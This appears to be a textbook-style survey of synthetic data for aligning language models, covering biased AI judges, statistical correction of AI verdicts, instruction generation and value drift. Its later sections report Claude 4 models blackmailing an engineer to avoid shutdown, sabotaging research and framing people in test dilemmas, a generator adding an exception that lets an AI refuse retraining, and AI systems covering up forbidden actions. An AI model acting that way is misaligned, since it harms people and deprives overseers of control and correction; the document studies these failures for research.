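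Even with good candidate sets, an AI judge can give verdicts that people would not. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases: AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers they see first, and answers from models like themselves. A developer can detect the bias towards the first answer by asking for each verdict again with the answers swapped. To measure the other two properly, the developer needs human verdicts on the same pairs.

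Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features of a response: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote the responses to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Because both versions in a pair had been rewritten, the feature was the main difference between them.

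Three people, four reward models and three commercial language models judged each pair. The reward models were all trained on the same public preference collection. Across the five features, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The commercial models chose the excessively agreeable answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

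To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training collection. When only one response used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon much more strongly than that slight lean would suggest, and people shown the test pairs did not share this preference. This is good evidence of amplification because the models' preferences can be compared with both the skew in the training data and human judgements.

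By contrast, the reward models probably did not amplify the preference for lists. Responses with lists won 65.5% of the training pairs that differed in list formatting, and the models chose them in 89.5% of the test pairs, but people chose lists in the test pairs about as often as the models did. The preference was probably just easier to see once other differences between the responses were removed.

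Some exaggeration comes from the way developers use reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18. But if the higher score always wins, the favoured response wins every time the two are otherwise equal, so a mild preference becomes an absolute one even if the rewards are accurate. This cannot explain the results for jargon and vagueness, because if a model only exaggerated a mild human preference, its choices would still match the majority's on most pairs.

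Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The bias enters where people mildly disfavor a feature but the reward model gives it higher scores.

Synthetic data also helped to correct these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by four or five points for lists and excessive agreement. The reward models had not favoured those last two features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected, which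 is why developers should measure a bias before training against it.

### AI preferences and real readers

Votes on public websites could also serve as a reference for human preferences. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. They then asked models from four families to write answers for each level.

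A language model scored the answers on logic, emotion and expressiveness, and its scores closely matched people's on a sample. When asked for more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, however, engagement rose with emotion and expressiveness and fell slightly with explicit logic. A program was trained to rank the AI answers by their intended level of engagement. The rank correlation between its order and the correct one was 0.947 on other AI answers, but −0.073 on real ones.

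This mainly shows how models write for engagement, which may differ from how they judge. In a smaller test, four models ranked real answers directly. The models' average correlations with the real order ranged from −0.127 to 0.182, so they would be poor substitutes for votes.

However, votes depend not only on readers' preferences but also on when an answer appeared and who saw it. When 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although they thought it less human in 93.3%. A judge could therefore agree with paid annotators and still fail to predict votes. Before measuring a judge's bias, the developer has to decide whether it should reproduce annotators' preferences or votes. This experiment had no seed of human verdicts, so it shows a mismatch between models and readers but not amplification.

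### Correcting 10,000 AI verdicts with 200 human ones

Prediction-powered inference (see "Finding out what the seed data lacks") also works for an AI judge's verdicts.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more detailed of two answers. An AI judge has compared 10,000 pairs and chosen the detailed answer in 70%. Another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, have verdicts from both the judge and a person:

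| | Person chose detailed | Person chose brief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose detailed | 98 | 38 | 136 |
| AI chose brief | 12 | 52 | 64 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The judge chose the detailed answer in 68% of these pairs and people did in 55%, so the judge's bias is about 13 points. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

The standard error of the correction is

√((d − b²)/n)

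where d is the share of pairs on which the two disagree, b is the bias and n is the number of doubly labelled pairs. Here d is 50/200, or 25%, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Uncertainty from the 10,000 AI verdicts adds almost nothing. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 50% to 64%.

The 200 human verdicts alone give 55% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the AI verdicts have barely improved the precision. Even a million more AI verdicts would leave the standard error at 3.4 points. Collecting 800 doubly labelled pairs would reduce it to 1.8.

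A better judge would also help. If the judge disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs and had a bias of 3 points, the standard error would be 1.6 points with the original 200 pairs. Matching that without a judge would take about 930 human verdicts. But no judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree with one another. If one person in four differs from the majority on a typical pair, even a judge that always predicts the majority view will disagree with 25% of individual verdicts.

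The correction is less precise for small groups. If 20 of the 200 verdicts came from rural users, and the judge disagreed with them at the same rate, the correction for that group would have a standard error of about 11 points. A single correction for everyone could also hide opposite biases, such as the judge overrating detail for one group and underrating it for another.

### Training on corrected verdicts

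The same subtraction works on the loss that a model minimises during training. Xia and colleagues use

corrected loss = AI loss on all AI-labelled pairs − (AI loss − human loss on doubly labelled pairs)

where "AI loss" and "human loss" mean the loss computed with each kind of verdict. Under their stricter assumptions, the part of the error that comes from the human sample shrinks in proportion to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement. This is the same dependence as in the example.

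Human verdicts often come from an older dataset with responses from other models. Xia and colleagues therefore give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. The weights must be estimated, which adds error. If the human-labelled pairs lack a certain kind of response, weighting cannot correct the judge's verdicts on that kind.

A test on summaries of Reddit posts used an AI judge deliberately biased towards long answers. The target verdicts, which stood in for human ones, covered 20% of the pairs. Training on a simple mixture of the judge's verdicts and the target verdicts produced a model that won 71.8% of comparisons with reference summaries. The corrected loss raised this to 74.6%, and training on target verdicts for every pair gave 81.6%.

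The target verdicts came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged these results. The test therefore shows that the method can move a model towards a chosen judge's preferences. With target verdicts for only 5% of the pairs, the correction gained 2.4 points when judged by Haiku, but 0.4, within the margin of error, when judged by a GPT model not used in the training. A second correction method lost 5.3 points when judged by the GPT model, with target verdicts for 30% of the pairs.

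Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, tested a similar loss with real human verdicts on pairs of generated images. They had 1,250 pairs with human verdicts and 3,750 that a vision-language model had judged. Their loss amounts to training each human-labelled pair towards the target

AI verdict + ((n + N)/n) × (human verdict − AI verdict)

where n is the number of human-labelled pairs, N is the number with only AI verdicts, and a verdict is 0 or 1. If the two verdicts agree, the target does not change. If they disagree, the training corrects the mistake with extra force, to make up for similar mistakes that nobody has checked. The multiplier is 4 in this case, but it would be 51 for 200 human-labelled pairs and 10,000 others, so one careless human verdict could do a lot of damage. Pham and colleagues reduced it to 2 by filling half of each training batch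 with human-labelled pairs.

They scored the images with PickScore, a program trained on human choices, on which higher is better:

| Verdicts used for training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The scores varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 across 15 random seeds. Simple mixing did little or no better than using the human verdicts alone, while the corrected loss did about as well as training on four times as many human verdicts. On a second dataset, where the AI judge agreed with people 93% of the time instead of 83%, the correction made almost no difference. The corrected loss still outperformed simple mixing with as few as 100 human-labelled pairs, though by a smaller margin.

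In blind comparisons, people preferred the corrected model's images to those from simple mixing 54.1% of the time, not counting ties, with a 95% interval from 50.4% to 57.7%. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human verdicts to the corrected one by 54.0% to 46.0%. The correction therefore helps, but less than the PickScore results suggest.

These methods work only if the AI judge has not learned from the human verdicts used to correct it. Otherwise, it will agree with those verdicts unusually often, and the correction will shrink towards zero while the judge's mistakes on other pairs remain. The methods also correct only verdicts. If nobody saw a traditional answer, 200 human verdicts cannot show how the judge would misjudge one.

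### Growing 210,000 preference pairs from web documents

Some developers make all three parts of the record synthetic. In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced 210,000 preference pairs for the humanities and social sciences, where questions rarely have a single right answer. Their seed dataset was a selection from 30 million web documents and contained no human verdicts.

The process had five steps:

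1. Software and a language model removed poor or irrelevant documents, and the model rewrote the rest to clean up their language.
2. The model wrote an instruction that could have produced each document.
3. The model followed that instruction to write a new document, and discarded the instruction if the two documents differed too much in content.
4. The model scored both documents for readability, usefulness and "human touch", which includes emotion, literary variety and depth, using criteria written by experts.
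5. The model took the higher-scoring document and wrote a version with less human touch. If the scores were close enough, the original became the preferred response and the weaker version the rejected one.

The last step avoids pairs that are too easy. If every preferred response were a web document and every rejected one came from a model, the trained model could learn to recognise the source instead of the quality.

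People therefore supplied the original documents and the scoring criteria but did not judge the pairs. To check the scoring, 20 annotators rated more than 400 of the model-written documents. The scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with the majority rating 86% of the time. But it had also written the new documents, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to overrate them compared with the web documents. The check could not measure that bias because it included no web documents.

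Their evaluation covered 17 benchmarks, including tests of writing, role-playing, emotional understanding and general knowledge. Qwen3-8B scored higher on average after training on these pairs than after training on any of the 11 alternatives. On the four types of human-preference task, its average score was 0.71 points higher than with the strongest alternative. These tests could detect a general gain in quality or a loss of knowledge. However, AI judges scored some of them, and may favor the same kinds of responses as the scoring model. The team also built a blind human comparison to check the gains without AI judges.

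An average score cannot show whether anyone's preferences are missing from the training data. The criteria always reward more human touch, so plain, unemotional prose loses every comparison on that dimension, even for readers who prefer it. The seed contained no verdicts to compare with the output, so the study cannot distinguish inherited bias from amplified or introduced bias.

To detect a lost preference, a developer needs verdicts from several people on the same pairs. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, while Community Alignment has at least ten for each of 2,582 prompts. With data like this, a developer could train one reward model on the human verdicts alone and another on the expanded set, then measure how often each matches held-out verdicts from different groups. If 30% of annotators prefer plain answers, and the first model chooses them closer to 30% of the time but the second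 only 10%, the expansion has probably suppressed a real preference.

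## Expanding small sets of instructions and principles for alignment

Developers can also use a language model to generate the demonstrations they need before preference training, starting from a small seed set of human-written instructions or only a statement of principles.

### The instruction loop

Self-Instruct, from 2022, grows instructions in a loop:

1. Pick a few tasks at random from a pool, which at first contains only tasks that people wrote.
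2. Show them to a language model and ask for new ones.
3. Discard any new task whose wording is too close to one already in the pool.
4. Add the surviving tasks to the pool and repeat.

The developers wrote 175 seed tasks, and GPT-3 used them to generate about 52,000 instructions, along with an answer to each task. In 2023, Stanford University's Alpaca project used the same 175 seeds and a newer OpenAI model to produce another 52,000. Alpaca drew its prompt examples only from the seeds and used the generated instructions it kept to check for duplicates. In both collections, people wrote about 0.3% as many tasks as the models did.

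Self-Instruct measured the diversity of its instructions by counting the main verb and its object in each one, such as "write" and "story". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the instructions. This indicates that the instructions cover many kinds of task, but it does not show whose questions are missing.

The loop can narrow the data at the first step. Even if the 175 seeds had been a random sample of what users ask, a kind of request that makes up 0.5% of use would have had a 42% chance of being missing. A few researchers wrote the seeds, so they also have collection bias.

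The duplicate filter can narrow the data further. It uses ROUGE-L, which for two instructions of a and b words is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + b)

where L is the largest number of words that appear in both in the same order. Self-Instruct discards a new instruction that scores above 0.7 against any earlier one. "Should I tell my boss that I am ill?" and "Should I tell my boss that I am pregnant?" share eight of nine words and score 0.89, so the filter would discard the second, although the two need different advice. "Write a poem about autumn" and "Compose some verses on the season when leaves fall" score 0, so the filter would keep both.

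According to *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025), the filter also discards a larger share of new instructions as the pool grows, and Self-Instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. Many of the instructions it keeps add little. The paper cites Alpagasus, which used ChatGPT to select 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples and trained a model on them that did at least as well as one trained on the full set.

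### Choosing and scoring seeds

Kim and colleagues' method, SeDi-Instruct, raises the filter's threshold to 0.85, which cuts the share of instructions discarded from about half to about 20%. To limit the harm from near-duplicates, it groups the instructions into clusters and puts one from each cluster in every training batch. This changes the order in which the model sees the tasks but adds no new kinds of task.

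The method also replaces seeds during training. Every ten steps, it finds the batch with the largest gradient norm, a measure of how much the examples would change the model, and adds that batch's most novel instructions to the seeds. It scores each existing seed by how many of the instructions generated from it pass the filter, and removes low-scoring seeds.

Kim and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B and report 5.2% higher accuracy than with traditional methods, at 36% lower cost. This suggests the method is a cheaper way to train a capable model, but higher benchmark accuracy does not show that coverage is wider. A large gradient can come from a wrong answer as well as from an unfamiliar task. A seed about an uncommon subject might also get a low score if the generator handles the subject poorly and repeats itself. Because no person reviews the replacements, model-written tasks can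 gradually displace the human-written ones.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, look for rare tasks directly. They pooled about 7 million existing instructions and had a language model tag each one with the knowledge and skills it requires. After merging similar tags, they had 21,378. They then selected about 1.2 million seeds by four criteria:

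- Long-tail: the instruction has a tag that appears fewer than 200 times. They also took a random 30% of instructions with tags that appear 200 to 500 times.
- Complex: it has more than four tags.
- Hard to follow: training on similar data barely improves the model's predictions of the answer.
- Undertrained: the untrained model predicts the answer unusually badly.

A model rewrote these seeds into harder and more varied tasks. Du and colleagues also compared a trained model's answers with reference answers, and generated new questions about whatever it got wrong. The finished dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.5 million instructions. They trained Llama-3-8B on it and on several older datasets, and an AI judge compared the answers with those of a 2023 version of GPT-4:

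| Training data | Instructions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.1% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6% |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7% |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1.46 million | 36.2% |

Size alone does not explain the scores, since GenQA is the largest dataset and has one of the lowest scores. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing rare seeds, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and in the models that wrote their answers. Du and colleagues also used a much stronger model than GPT-3.

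Their definition of rare also excludes tags that appeared fewer than 100 times, which they deleted as noise. A subject with 99 examples among 7 million could therefore disappear from the tagging system. A subject missing from all the source datasets never gets a tag. A developer with fifty seeds has too few examples to count tags this way.

### Values that come with the instructions

Instruction data can also give a model opinions that nobody planned to teach. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed or neutral, and its labels agreed with human judgement in 92 of 100 checked cases.

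Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, an instruction dataset of real users' conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, the instruction dataset generated from 175 seed examples, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

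The models moved towards the stances in their training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's answers are mostly neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote them, tended to avoid taking sides. They connect Alpaca's skew with the fact that synthetic instruction data generally tends towards agreeable answers. That would mean the generation process introduced the bias, but they did not measure the stances in Alpaca's 175 seeds, so Alpaca could have inherited or amplified a skew from the seeds.

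Preference training came next. The table shows how much three methods changed the supportive share, in percentage points, when the researchers used a popular preference dataset called UltraFeedback. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of direct preference optimisation that does not compare the model with its earlier version:

| Topic | PPO | Direct preference optimisation | SimPO |
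|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data rarely change a model's values. Most of the figures fit that conclusion, but those of 20 and 27 points are not small. Neutral answers also fell by 10 to 13 points under direct preference optimisation, which its low figures do not reflect.

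Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts and trained on those pairs. When the supportive response was always the preferred one, direct preference optimisation moved the Llama model's stance on immigration by 0.53, on a scale where 1 is a complete change. SimPO moved it by 0.15, and PPO did not move it, probably because its penalty for departing from the earlier model was too strong. When the opposing response was preferred, direct preference optimisation shifted the stance only part of the way towards opposition.

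A developer therefore cannot count on later preference training to correct a skew in the instructions. Deleting the skewed examples may not work either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini models acquired in instruction training and found that filtering often failed to remove them. In two cases, this was largely because the model that wrote the answers had passed the traits on (see "Checking that each sample still means what was intended").

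### Starting from written principles

A developer who wants the data to reflect particular values can start by stating those values as principles. A principle such as "respect people's privacy" doesn't describe any situations, so the generator has to supply both the situations and an interpretation of the principle.

The early systems relied on more human work than their short lists of principles suggest. The original Constitutional AI, from 2022, used 16 principles to teach a model to avoid harm. People wrote about 42,000 prompts to provoke bad answers, and a model expanded the set to about 183,000. People also made the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful. For Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA released in 2024, people annotated about 20,000 examples, and models generated more than 98% of the data used for instruction and preference training.

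A generator can also change the principle itself. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to generate documents about an AI that accepts correction and retraining even in extreme cases. The prompts Claude wrote for this included an exception Lundqvist had not requested, which allowed an AI to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never agreed to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on, although the same technique worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the exception may not have caused the failure, but it shows how a generator could introduce bias before producing any samples. Every document would repeat the exception, and a checker comparing the documents with the altered principle would find nothing wrong.

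### Training on advice, documents and stories

Anthropic tested several ways to expand a statement of principles after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that is about to be shut down finds evidence of an engineer's affair and can use it for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different synthetic datasets and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests:

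| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first set of test-like cases, the assistant always resisted the temptation, but often without discussing it. To generate the answers for the second set, the researchers added an instruction to think carefully about rules and honesty, then removed it before training. The assistant's actions were equally good in both sets, so the large difference came from the reasoning.

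In the advice set, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user asks whether a power grid's automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. To make these conversations, a model derived principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. It invented situations that tested each principle, wrote and revised the user's message, and drafted an answer. Finally, it rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Skipping the revision of the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

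The more important difference appeared in a separate automated audit of many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while training on the advice set gave the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because the test can then no longer detect a problem that mostly remains.

The comparison does not prove that the advice set did better because it was further from the test. The advice set's answers went through an extra round of rewriting, so the sets differed in the quality of their reasoning as well as in their situations. The generator also received a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The advice set was therefore close to the test in subject, though its form was very different.

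The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. To generate the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, split them into several thousand subtypes, wrote several documents for each subtype, and then revised them. This resembles the stratified prompting described earlier, although any type of document that Claude does not list will still be missing from the training data. The researchers also banned seven common names, including Chen and Sarah, in the prompts to reduce repetition.

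A large mixture of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not mention the test and the stories were not written about such dilemmas. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories that showed healthy ways to handle difficult conversations reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

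### How far alignment training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less favourable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

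The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and described the ones that worked best, so their results show that broad improvement is possible, not that it is usual. Because they used the three dilemmas to guide that search, the separate audit is better evidence than the low rates on the dilemmas. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it covers more models and more kinds of behaviour.

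Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and in larger models. However, each method only had to generalise to other tests of the same problem, and all ten problems already had public benchmarks. A developer expanding a small seed often wants good behaviour in situations that nobody has described yet, which is a harder requirement.

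### Gaps in situations, reasons and values

Resemblance to the seed is therefore a poor measure of success for alignment data. If a developer's seed consisted of a few blackmail dilemmas, test-like cases would get higher similarity scores than conversations about power grids or stories about patient AIs, even though the test-like cases were the ones that failed to improve results on the separate audit.

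A small seed dataset for alignment can leave out situations the model will later face. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools, and Anthropic now thinks this was largely why the models misbehaved when they had to act on their own. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing training conversations, the models' behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the requests stayed the same and the conversations didn't require the tools.

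Other seed datasets cover enough situations but don't explain their answers. A developer might write fifty correct one-sentence refusals, and a generator that copied them faithfully would produce ten thousand more with no explanation. The results with and without ethical reasoning suggest that adding explanations to the original fifty would be a better use of time than generating more refusals.

A seed dataset can also leave out some values, as when every example about a contested subject takes the same side. Generating more situations and better reasons would not fix this and could make the one-sided answers more persuasive. The developer needs to either add examples from people who disagree or decide openly that the model should take that side.

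To test how a model handles situations missing from the seed, a developer can leave out every example of one kind of situation instead of holding out random examples. Suppose a hospital has 60 example conversations, ten in each of six situations. A random split would probably put all six situations in both the seed and the test set, so the test would mostly measure how well the model handles situations like those in the seed. If the developer instead leaves out every conversation in which a relative asks for a patient's records, the test shows whether the training carries over to that situation. Ten conversations are too few for a firm answer, so people should write more of them for the test.

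To test whether some values are missing, the developer can classify the stances in the seed, the expanded set and the trained model's answers. If 55% of the relevant seed examples, 67% of the generated ones and 80% of the model's answers support a position, the skew has grown at both steps. With only 20 relevant seed examples, however, the increase from 55% to 67% could be due to chance.
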